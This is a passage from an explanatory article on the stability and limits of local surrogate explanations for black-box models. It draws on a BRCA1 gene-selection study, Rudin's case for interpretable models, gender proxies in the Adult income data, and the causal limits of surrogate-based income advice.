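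*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related result for C-LIME, a variant of LIME. The distance between the explanations of two inputs is at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where G is the black box's steepest slope and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Halving the width doubles this limit but doesn't necessarily make the explanations differ more. For a linear black box, the explanation stays the same at any width.

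Widening the neighbourhood is not always possible. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) explains that the more complex a function is, the smaller the neighbourhoods in which a linear formula can approximate it. Stability is therefore hardest to guarantee for the black boxes that most need explaining.

### Fifteen stable genes out of 94

A breast cancer study shows how much difference the check can make. Craig and colleagues predicted the activity of BRCA1, a gene whose mutations raise the risk of early breast cancer, from the activity of 17,322 other genes. They had tumour samples from 536 patients and used 321 for training and 215 for testing. TabPFN, the teacher, received only the 500 genes most correlated with BRCA1, while the lasso formulas could use all 17,322.

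The local formulas had an R² of 0.670 on the test patients, compared with 0.666 for TabPFN and 0.579 for a single global lasso. The median local formula contained 94 genes, but typically only about 15 of them appeared in more than 90% of the refits. A doctor reading the original formula would also have seen about 79 genes whose selection depended partly on noise.

Some of those 79 may still matter. If two genes rise and fall together, the lasso may pick one in half of the refits and the other in the rest, so neither reaches 90% even though the pair is essential. The selection rates alone can't distinguish such a pair from two useless genes. And since every refit used the same 321 patients, the study doesn't show that the lasso would select the same 15 genes in another group of patients.

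The median effective sample size was 211, but for one patient it was only 3. For that patient, at most about six training patients can have substantial weight in the sense the theorem requires. Across six patients, at least one gene in any set of seven is a linear combination of the others, so the theorem's assumption fails for formulas of any realistic size.

The researchers also grouped the patients by their formulas. The genes FAM107A and KLF14 each appeared mainly in one group, and the global lasso had given both a weight of zero. Earlier studies had reported that both genes suppress tumours, which makes the finding plausible. But this is weak evidence, because many of the 17,322 genes have some published connection to cancer. A gene that helps to predict BRCA1 activity also does not necessarily influence it, and Craig and colleagues describe such genes only as candidates for further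 study.

### Should high-stakes decisions use a black box at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause serious harm. Rudin recommends building interpretable models from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where such models could replace black boxes.

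The example of correlated features supports this argument. A judge given the formula 3x₂ as an explanation would be misled about the black box, despite the R² of 0.98. If the court used 3x₂ itself to decide, the formula would be the actual reason for the decision, and the defendant could challenge it directly.

A common reply is that simple models are less accurate. *LIMIS* reports the average precision of several models on two classification tasks, where a higher score means that the model is better at ranking positive cases above negative ones:

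| Model | Adult (income) | Weather (rain) |
|---|---|---|
| One depth-3 tree | 0.639 | 0.584 |
| One logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | 0.810 | 0.713 |
| Local depth-3 trees imitating XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.707 |

How much performance is lost by replacing XGBoost with a simple model depends on the simple model. On the income data, a single tree loses 0.17 but logistic regression loses 0.05, and on the weather data logistic regression loses 0.01. Logistic regression is harder to understand than a small tree, because it has a weight for each of the 108 columns in the income data. Better interpretable models may exist for these tasks. On this evidence, anyone who defends a black box for its accuracy should first compare it with a serious interpretable alternative.

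Craig and colleagues largely agree with Rudin, so their local formulas make the predictions themselves. A patient's formula therefore can't misrepresent a separate model's decision. However, TabPFN's predictions determine which other patients count as similar, so the patient could check the arithmetic but not why she was compared with those people.

### A readable formula from an opaque selector

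*LIMIS* has a similar weakness because, as the paper acknowledges, its selector is also a black box. The selector's example weights determine the final formula, so two selectors could produce surrogates with equal fidelity but different coefficients, and the reader would have no way to tell which to believe.

This matters when people use surrogates to look for discrimination. *LIMIS* reports that gender, marital status and race had little importance in its surrogates of XGBoost for most groups of people, and suggests using the weights to check whether such features play a significant role. But the Adult data also has a relationship feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Since husbands are married men, a surrogate could put weight on "husband" when XGBoost relies on gender, or the reverse. Low weights on gender therefore don't rule out discrimination by XGBoost.

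A more direct test is to change the recorded gender and run XGBoost again. This would show whether the model uses that column, but not whether it infers gender from "husband". The risk is greater if the model's owner wants to hide something. Patel cites earlier research in which an adversary used harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations to conceal a biased model.

Users of *LIMIS* could also train several selectors from different random starting points and compare the coefficients of the resulting surrogates. Training ten selectors on the Adult data would take about three and a half hours, at about 21 minutes each. Agreement between them would rule out the starting point as a source of instability, but all ten could still be wrong in the same way, so the paper's warning that its surrogates are not the ground truth would still apply.

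### Advice for raising a predicted income

The income suggestions in *LIMIS* show what someone can and can't learn about the world from a surrogate. One was to move to a federal job, another was to get a master's degree and increase capital gains to $6,000, and a third was to move from sales to tech support. Two were to reduce capital losses.

The researchers checked each change by running XGBoost on the edited input, which is better evidence than a fidelity score. This confirms that each change works on the model, but other changes might work too, and a different tree with the same fidelity could suggest a different one. The nearest condition in a tree is also not necessarily the easiest for a person to change. Getting a master's degree takes years, and a capital gain comes from an investment, so a person can't simply decide to have one.

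The test can't show that the changes would raise anyone's real income. XGBoost learned which features tend to occur with high incomes, and some of those features may be results of a high income. For instance, people who earn more have more money to invest, which can lead to capital gains. People with a master's degree may also differ from others in ways the census didn't record. *LIMIS* notes that most of the suggestions agree with expectations and cites economic studies of education and wealth. Those studies may support the advice, but the surrogate adds no evidence about causes.

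*LIMIS* also proposes this kind of analysis for rejected loan applicants and for patients who want to know how to reverse a predicted diagnosis. If the bank uses the model's output as its decision, an applicant who changes the right input will get the loan. But a patient who takes a drug to lower a fever might change a prediction of flu without curing the flu.
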